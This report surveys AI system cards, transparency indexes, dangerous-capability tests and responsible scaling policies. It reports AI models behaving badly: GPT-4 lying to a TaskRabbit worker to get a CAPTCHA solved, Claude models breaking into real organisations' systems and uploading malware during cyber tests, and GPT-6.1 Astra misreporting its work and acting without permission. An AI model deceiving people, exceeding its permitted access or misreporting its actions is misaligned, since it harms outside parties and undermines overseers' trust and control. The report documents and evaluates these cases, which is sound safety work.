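Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, covers one model released in two versions. Fable is for the general public and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available only to vetted users. The card reports tests of how the model handles harmful requests and whether it could help make chemical or biological weapons, speed up AI research or carry out cyberattacks. METR, an outside group that tests advanced models, examined the model's ability to do AI research.

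Anthropic included unfavourable results. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It said it was uncertain about this judgement. After incidents during cybersecurity tests, it also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", and discussed the change in a separate Risk Report.

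The card for the next version, released in November, is even more detailed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, lists sections on whether the model escapes from closed test environments, cheats on impossible tasks, publishes harmful material in public software libraries or notices that someone is grading it. The UK's AI Security Institute contributed tests. Anthropic has also moved much of its work on the model's possible welfare into a separate report.

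Some of these pages contain evidence that a specialist can use. In one exercise, 16 people worked with the model on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of them thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The card also records the model's lapses of judgement, such as overrating how new an idea was.

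Mowshowitz nonetheless complained that readers could not tell "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold" for stronger safeguards. The scores go up with each model, and Anthropic decides whether they have gone up enough to require those safeguards. Mowshowitz thought most of those decisions were good, including the one on biology, and disagreed with one about AI research. But readers who don't know in advance which result would have counted as a failure must largely trust the company's judgement, however many results the card contains. Even with a clear threshold, the tests might not support a claim of safety.

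Outsiders also need to be able to repeat a test, or at least see how the developer ran it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 13 companies made this possible. Twelve had published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM had released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four had tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, but only IBM had made those tests repeatable. No company adequately disclosed how much of its test material was also in the training data, an overlap that can inflate scores.

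Many companies also left out facts that the original card included in its first section. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. In some places, a newer card contained less than an older one. In its GPT-4 system card, OpenAI explained how reviewers and automated systems detected misuse, and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. Wan and colleagues found the corresponding passage in the card for o3, a 2025 model, much sparser.

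The extra length has therefore helped readers who follow dangerous capabilities much more than those who want to check the results independently or know what went into the model. A 2026 system card contains information about dangerous capabilities that no 2019 document did.

### Did the industry become less transparent?

The Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no items about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 40 in the third and latest edition, published in December 2025, down from 58 the year before. Meta fell from 60 to 31. Wan and colleagues described this as a reversal of earlier progress, but the two editions did not measure the same companies in the same way, so the drop is not strong evidence of decay.

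Only 9 of the 100 items used to score companies stayed the same. The researchers altered 36 and added 55 new ones. Many items became harder. For example, a company could once earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A few became easier. For example, companies had to name only their five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

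The list of companies also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney entered the Index in 2025 with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14. The nine companies that appeared in both years averaged 49 in 2025, so adding the four newcomers lowered the overall average by more than 8 points, about half of the reported fall.

The source of the information also differed between the two years. In 2024 all nine returning companies wrote their own reports for the Index, often revealing things they had never published. In 2025 Mistral and Anthropic did not, so the researchers compiled their reports from public sources. Reports compiled this way scored about half as much on average as those written by companies, partly because some of the information wasn't public. Removing these differences one at a time shrinks the fall in scores.

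| Companies compared | Change in average score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | Down 17 points |
| The nine scored in both years | Down 5 to 6 points |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | Down 1 to 2 points |

A drop of one or two points on a harder test is not evidence of a general decline. But some of those seven companies' scores changed much more than their average did. OpenAI's score fell from 49 to 35 and Meta's collapsed, while IBM's rose from 64 to 95 and that of Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72.

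Some companies withdrew information, regardless of how they were scored. AI21 Labs had published the size of its training data, the computing power it used and its carbon emissions, but in 2025 it published none of these. OpenAI stopped naming its provider of computing power. Meta had described the risk categories behind Llama 2's restrictions in a technical report, but released neither a technical report nor a similar description for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues chose these as examples and did not count every loss and gain, so the examples show that particular companies became more secretive, but not how common this was.

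Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM, which runs the project, reports in its summary *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. One company that declined told the researchers its team was too busy.

The Index has also led companies to disclose new information. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 companies that signed the White House pledge had published nothing by the end of 2024 on how they protected their models from theft. In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies described such measures. The two groups of companies differ, but some of the 8 disclosed their measures for the first time because the researchers had asked. Companies remain most secretive about training data, though the EU now requires developers to publish a summary of it.

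The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a firm building a product on someone else's model takes on that model's risks, so it has reason to ask about the model's data and faults. Mitchell and colleagues had a similar reader in mind in 2018, and documentation seems to have stayed more informative where that reader is the paying customer. Amazon is an exception, scoring 39 despite a similar business. IBM's near-perfect score may also be partly due to coaching, since almost all its answers follow the format of the researchers' examples. IBM still disclosed facts that most rivals keep secret, including the total cost of one of its models, $10 million.

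Each of these documents depends on the people inside the company who write it. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's complaint doesn't show that any particular system card was wrong, but he knew how OpenAI produced them, and outsiders have little means of checking either account.

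## Dangerous-capability evaluations

When developers say in a system card that a model is safe enough to release, they rely heavily on tests of whether the model could help cause a catastrophe. In 2022 and 2023, a small group of researchers worked out how to run such tests. Within two years the leading developers were publishing results with every major model.

### The original design

A full test has five steps.

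1. **Threat.** The testers describe how a model could contribute to severe harm, including who would use it and which part of the job it would do.
2. **Proxy task.** Nobody can let a model try the real thing, so the testers choose a safer task that needs similar skills.
3. **Elicitation.** They try to draw out the most the model can do, using better prompts, software tools, extra training or repeated attempts.
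4. **Threshold.** Before they see the results, they state which result would count as dangerous.
5. **Decision.** The developer acts on the result by adding safeguards, delaying the release or stopping training.

GPT-4 was one of the first models to go through something like a dangerous-capability evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic let the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, test GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release. The team later became independent as METR. Beth Barnes, who led it, wrote in March 2023 that the threat the team had in mind was a model that could gain resources and evade human oversight on its own.

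ARC examined whether a program built around GPT-4 could earn money, set up copies of itself and become harder to shut down. The program would start with a rented cloud server, a little money and an account for using a language model. When GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, the researchers had it write messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker then gave it the answer.

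The story became famous, but ARC's overall finding was that the models of the day could not survive and spread by themselves. ARC's elicitation was limited because it could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on relevant tasks) and did not have the version that OpenAI eventually released. Later that year, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four AI agents on twelve tasks of this kind. The agents' success depended heavily on the prompts and the software around the model. A developer's fine-tuning for unrelated reasons could also make a model much better at the tasks.

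There was also no agreement on what should follow from the result of the GPT-4 test. OpenAI did not publish a policy on dangerous capabilities until December 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), published in May of that year, gave the fullest early account of what should follow from a test. Its contributors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, deception and help with acquiring weapons. It proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, assuming that someone misused it or that the model itself misbehaved.

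Under their plan, a worrying result could delay or pause training as well as release. They advised developers not to promise customers or investors firm release dates, and suggested that regulators might set a minimum time for testing. They also wanted separate tests, called alignment evaluations, to check whether a model was inclined to use its abilities harmfully.

Shevlane and colleagues foresaw several ways the tests could go wrong. People might trust a good result too much. A model might have abilities that nobody had discovered yet. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps greatly improved its performance. A developer could also train a model to pass the tests, as Volkswagen had built cars to pass emissions tests.

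### High scores and no stated limit

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety claims, reviewed the test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He concluded that the published results mostly did not support the companies' claims that most of their models lacked dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's biology tests of its o3 model are the clearest example. The company reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation", meaning scores are too near the maximum to tell a strong model from a stronger one. On the other three, o3 matched human experts or beat them by a wide margin. OpenAI said that several of its biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which is its threshold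 for "High" risk. It still placed o3 below that threshold, without explaining how the scores supported this decision or what result would have led it to rate o3 "High".

OpenAI may still have been right about o3. Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, and a real weapons project would take months and involve many steps that a short test leaves out. But if a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, the test is useful only when a low score suggests that the model is safe. Once o3 matched the experts, OpenAI needed other evidence of safety, such as a trial with novices in a laboratory, and it reported none.

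Stein-Perlman found similar gaps elsewhere.

| Model and danger | What the company published | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, biology | Scores on six multiple-choice tests and a mention of red teaming | Any comparison with human experts |
| OpenAI's Deep Research, cyberattack | 70% on professional-level hacking challenges | The score that would indicate danger |
| Claude Sonnet 4, biology | Many scores, some with thresholds | What the thresholds meant and which tests had decided the matter |
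| Claude Opus 4, cyberattack | "Generally higher performance" than an earlier model on three simulated networks | The scores |

Google's cybersecurity results were low enough to make its claim plausible, though it did not state a limit either. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for biological and cyber dangers, and Amazon said it had done some light red teaming of its Nova models, but neither published the results. Stein-Perlman knew of no other company that had run such tests.

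The review also found that one of the originators had relaxed its own standard. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that models had become too good at one set of laboratory-biology questions for a score to rule out danger. Its report on Claude 4 a few months later used the same questions without repeating the warning. This is better evidence of decay than a low industry average because it compares the same company on the same test. But it is only one test among many, and Anthropic did judge that Opus 4, the stronger of the two Claude 4 models, might be dangerous.

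### How hard the testers try

A tester can underestimate a model by giving it too few attempts at a task. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so a user who tries ten times has about an 89% chance of at least one success. A report based on single attempts would still make the task look mostly out of the model's reach.

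The real gain is usually smaller, because attempts are not fully independent. If a model scores 20% on a set of tasks because it always solves the same fifth of them and never solves the rest, ten attempts at each task will still yield 20%. The user also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy with a program that either runs or crashes but much harder with advice about growing a virus.

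Even so, the number of attempts has made a very large difference to scores. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with several attempts per task and got about 0.72. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed one attempt on their tests of this kind, though Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten.

Scores also depend on the prompts and tools used in testing. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. METR had already scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on the same tasks. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain why. Stein-Perlman chose these cases because they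 looked bad, and the companies published too little for anyone to tell how typical they were.

Eliciting a model's capabilities well takes skilled people and time, and developers may have a reason not to search thoroughly for dangerous ones. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first scaling policy. Karnofsky said that rules that would have forced the company to slow down created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

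### From missing abilities to safeguards

During 2025 the companies changed their argument for why their models were safe to release. Anthropic said in May that Claude Opus 4 might be able to give dangerous help with biological weapons, and within a few months OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had said much the same about their best models. They now argued that filters would block dangerous answers and that security would stop criminals from stealing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights could run the model without the filters.

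This fixed part of the problem with o3, because a company that admits a model may be dangerous no longer has to defend a doubtful claim that it isn't, and has a reason to build protections before the evidence is conclusive. But the company then has to show that its safeguards work, and in the summer of 2025 the evidence for that was uneven. Anthropic and OpenAI described their filters and published reasonable tests of them. Google disclosed almost nothing about how its safeguards worked, and xAI said it had "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they performed.

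Capability tests also remained necessary, because the companies had conceded that their models might help extremists, but not that they could substantially help a state. The same problem therefore returned with better-equipped attackers and harder tests. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic made a similar distinction between making a known weapon and developing a new one.

### Measuring what AI adds

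Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that developers should measure how much further a person gets with a model than with a search engine. They call this difference harmful capability uplift. A quiz score doesn't measure it. They propose comparing three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search but no AI, the AI alone, and people using the AI. The uplift ratio is the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. If the unaided group completes 10% of a proxy task on average and the aided group 30%, the ratio is 3. Comparing the aided group with the AI alone shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on what the model told them.

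Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already run studies of this kind. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the samples were too small, some studies lacked control groups, and the methods differed too much for comparison. They also argue that missing a real effect is worse in a safety test than reporting a false one, which reverses the usual statistical priority. A study should therefore be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would cause concern, perhaps a ratio of 5. A company should not treat "no significant difference" as proof of safety.

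The choice of baseline can decide the result. For example, a novice might complete 1% of a task without AI, and 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% with four successive models. A company that compares each model with its predecessor will find a ratio of 2 every time and never reach a threshold of 5. Compared with the novice without AI, the third model has a ratio of 8 and the fourth a ratio of 16, so both pass the threshold.

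The ratio can also mislead in other ways. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 5% gives a ratio of 5, while a rise from 20% to 80% gives only 4, although far more people gained the ability. If nobody in the unaided group succeeds, a single success with AI makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning of a new capability, but in a small study it could easily be luck. Publishing the success rates next to the ratio would address most of these problems.

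The harder objection is that a good trial takes months, and new models arrive faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using cheap automated tests to predict the uplift from minor new versions, and saving human trials for spot checks and for versions whose predicted uplift is worrying. Anthropic's exercise with viruses that infect bacteria had no control group and relied instead on people's estimates of how long the work would have taken without the model. Such estimates are quick to collect but are weaker evidence than watching people attempt the work without the model.

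### An outside review that disagreed

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to the original design than most company reports did in 2025. They cover the whole argument from test results to conclusion, which the o3 report left out. In a review published in March 2026, METR (2026) assessed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would carry out sabotage. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible", but considered several steps in the argument weak without further analysis and experiments. Its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, evidence that nobody has when deciding whether to release a model.

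Two months later, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. This does not mean that the risk was high, but METR, an outside reviewer, had seen enough of the case and some non-public material to say where the reasoning fell short. Opus 4.6 was already on sale, so the review came too late to affect its release.

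### When a changed model needs new tests

A test result applies to the version of the model that was tested. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to evaluate any update that might increase risk before launching it, and to repeat the whole process for large changes. They suggested judging the size of a change by the amount of extra training or by the improvement on important benchmarks.

Google's safety framework similarly called for new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, the update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The ordinary Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

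The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for its Deep Think update. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked further, Google added that it had run extra safety tests and that these showed the model was fit for release. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model, and that the public had used a frontier model for that week while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

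That inference is reasonable, but Google's two replies don't confirm it. The score increase is also measured against the ordinary model rather than the previous version of Deep Think, so it may exaggerate what the update added. Skill at abstract puzzles is also only loosely related to skill at making weapons. If Google did run additional tests before the launch, it may have kept to its rule. Outsiders could not tell, because Google had not published the results and it alone decided what counted as a "material" increase. OpenAI had a similar dispute with critics that month over the wording of its own policy and the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

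### Tests that changed a decision

The best evidence that capability tests still matter comes from OpenAI, which had explained its o3 results poorly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards for a model at the "Critical" level during development as well as before release. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

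On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. In further testing over the next weeks, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Security experts also had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it succeeded against both.

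OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, declared that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The general release followed on September 3.

In 2025 OpenAI used a nearly saturated biology test and did not explain what the score meant. In 2026 it replaced a saturated cybersecurity test with harder ones and compared the results with a definition it had already published. Its practice improved while the stakes rose. But OpenAI still made the decision alone, since it wrote the threshold and judged whether its safeguards were good enough. Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release.

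Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

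OpenAI gave up a product that was better than its existing ones at long tasks and at writing when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so the tests behind the decision were clearly more than a formality. But these were alignment evaluations, which the model failed because of how it behaved. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would cancel a well-behaved model because of what it could do. When the original Astra showed a dangerous capability, OpenAI delayed it and added safeguards. The circumstances also favoured caution. OpenAI had just paused training of its most advanced models after its agents accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

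### Tests that reached real systems

In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly run test could itself do harm, and advised testers to set up safety protocols. Three years later, several companies discovered that their models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems.

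The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which Claude had to retrieve a piece of secret information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the exercises. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could search. Nobody had checked every possible internet connection beforehand, and nobody monitored the runs as they happened. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and the evidence had been in Anthropic's records since then.

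Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that Claude had believed the real systems were part of a simulation. It withdrew that assessment in September, after its researchers replayed parts of the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and changed the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection, and said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account of what it believed.

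It also reported a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test without the usual safeguards. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the break-in in March, when METR counted the model's uneventful weeks of public use in its favour. Because the break-in happened under test conditions, it does not contradict METR's point about public use, but a reviewer of sabotage risk would want such evidence.

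The same contractor had built all four exercises, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the affair as a problem more with the supply of evaluations than with the models. Anthropic agrees that a sealed environment would have prevented these four incidents, but it would not have helped in a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. In that case, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

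The exercises were still demanding enough for the models to do real damage, but supervision had fallen behind. Anthropic could run hundreds of thousands of tests but had not arranged for anyone to follow them closely. It had no warning of the behaviour from its other safety tests either. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

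Anthropic has since added one. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly saying that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure what they would do on the real internet. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR will have access to other transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

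## Responsible scaling policies

A dangerous-capability evaluation protects nobody unless the company acts on the result. In a responsible scaling policy, a developer promises in advance to have certain safeguards ready when a model reaches a stated threshold, or else to pause. ("Scaling" is the industry's word for making models more capable, mostly by training larger ones with more computing power.)

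### The if-then design

METR, then called ARC Evals, published the first general account of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, in September 2023. It credited much of the design to the researcher Paul Christiano and thanked Holden Karnofsky, among others, for help with the framing.

METR's main example was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work of making a biological weapon. The model's developer would have to keep users, including its own staff, from getting that help, and keep criminals from stealing the weights. If it couldn't prevent misuse, it could not deploy the model, even internally. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as possible and build no more models with that ability until its security improved. For more extreme capabilities, such as automating AI research, METR thought the necessary protections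 might depend on scientific advances that nobody could schedule, so a pause might have no end date.

METR hoped responsible scaling policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Each side could accept a pause that took effect only when tests found danger. A supporter's post, *RSPs are pauses done right*, called this "evaluation-gated scaling". The approach depended on accurate tests, and METR warned that nobody could be sure of having them.

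METR also expected voluntary policies to be insufficient, and offered them as a first step that might teach regulators what worked. It suggested an escape clause in case cautious developers slowed down while reckless ones raced ahead. A developer could keep scaling if it thought its rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

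Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on September 19, 2023. It set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said it was adopting its policy "unilaterally" and described its promise to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

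### From one policy to twelve

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. They agreed to set risk thresholds and tie specific safeguards to them. Fortune (2025) noted that xAI, which had not joined the White House pledge, signed the Seoul commitments but later released Grok 4 without publishing its safety tests.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists what each framework contained. All twelve covered safeguards for deployed models, accountability and how the company would update the document. The if-then design was less common. Nine frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development, but only six had all three.

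SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the same twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it covered in an exemplary way.

| Company | SaferAI score | Thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
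|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | 16% | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
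| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

The median score was 18%. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard, taken from industries that have managed deadly risks for decades, so low scores are unsurprising. A more useful figure is 54%, the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had already made on each criterion. The gap was widest in governance, where the hypothetical company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies have long known how to set up a risk committee or an internal audit, but most AI developers had not written either into their frameworks. Even the hypothetical company would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods for it.

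The three earliest frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored an average of 29%, and the nine later ones averaged 16%. This drop is consistent with later companies copying the form of the earlier frameworks without the substance, but they also added commitments of their own. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best commitment came from a company outside the five leading developers. G42, which is based in the United Arab Emirates, promised a yearly external audit of its compliance, and NVIDIA promised regular safety drills. Such promises are easier to make for companies whose models are unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold soon. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason for caution about G42's third place.

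All these scores are based on what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than that. Stelling and colleagues also gave credit for having a commitment without judging its quality, so a company could earn points for a threshold set far too high to catch anything. Six companies that signed at Seoul, including Mistral and Inflection AI, had published no framework.

### From "will" to "may"

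Two companies, including xAI, revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. In the August version, xAI said only that it "may" give outside red teams fuller versions of its publications and "may" notify law enforcement.

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind promised to update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, through red teaming and revised threat models. In version 3.0, the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary". DeepMind also changed a threshold for AI research, replacing a reference to doubling the pace of 2020–2024 with one to "historical rates", and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". But version 3.0 was not weaker in every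 respect, since it covered more dangers, including manipulation and misaligned models.

Neither company explained these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they corrected the policies or weakened them. Some may have been sensible corrections, and practice inside the companies may not have changed at all.

Most of the twelve frameworks gave companies similar discretion over the most important decision, whether to pause. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would take one "as appropriate", and usually let senior executives make the final decision. METR's count of frameworks with conditions for halting therefore includes some whose conditions are weak.

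Several companies also measured their own risk against their competitors'. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so it might not apply if a rival had already released something equally dangerous. There is a case for this, since withholding a model adds little safety when the same capabilities are available elsewhere. But it also lets standards slip without anyone breaking a rule. If two companies each allow themselves to be 10% riskier than the other and take turns releasing models, then after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times (1.1^10) what it was at the start.

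### xAI's 50% limit

In August 2025 xAI published a numerical threshold for deployment, as critics of vague frameworks had asked. It would deploy only models that lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. In one MASK question, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers also ask the model the question without the role, to learn what it believes. If its answer under pressure contradicts that belief, the answer counts as a lie.

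A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported the figure and said it did not raise serious concerns, because the model was meant for coding and few people were likely to use it as a general assistant. It suggested that the safety training might be partly responsible, since it had taught the model to answer any request that wasn't clearly malicious.

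The published limit had no exception for coding models. xAI had also written on the same card that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running the test. Gallagher adds that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it writes and runs code on its own than when it chats. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

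Keeping to the limit would not have achieved much either. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a post on Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch blog, explains that MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to. A model with harmful aims of its own could recognise the test and answer honestly. A score below 50% doesn't mean that most answers are honest, because a model can also evade the question. Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, lied in 63% of cases, was honest in 14% and evaded or gave no clear answer in the rest.

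So xAI showed both kinds of decoupling that Bromley and Powell describe. It did not follow its rule, and the rule was badly suited to its purpose. The rule's numerical limit was still useful because it let outsiders see the breach within days, which they could not have done if xAI had only promised to keep dishonesty "acceptably low". xAI's draft had also included example thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the company dropped them from the final version. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released between the draft and the final version, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published that December, again lists a tendency to deceive users among the behaviours the company tests for.

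### Anthropic drops the pause

Anthropic had been loosening its own policy since 2024, though it recorded and explained the changes. In version 2.0, released in October 2024, it extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to improve their tests. It also stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, reasoning that tests chosen early might miss new dangers or set off false alarms. It instead required staff to argue that a model was well short of each threshold. In May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the range of insiders its security had to protect against.

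These changes were small next to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop if safeguards can't keep risk acceptable | Delay only in two stated competitive situations |
| Future safeguards | Tiers set out two levels beyond current capabilities | No further tiers; current ASL-3 protections stay |
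| Security against theft by states | A commitment for a later tier | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI research | Model can replace an entry-level remote researcher | Model can fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Reporting on risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models too |
| Public plans | No equivalent | A Roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
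| Outside review of risk | Input from experts | Required if a model is "highly capable" and the public report is heavily redacted |

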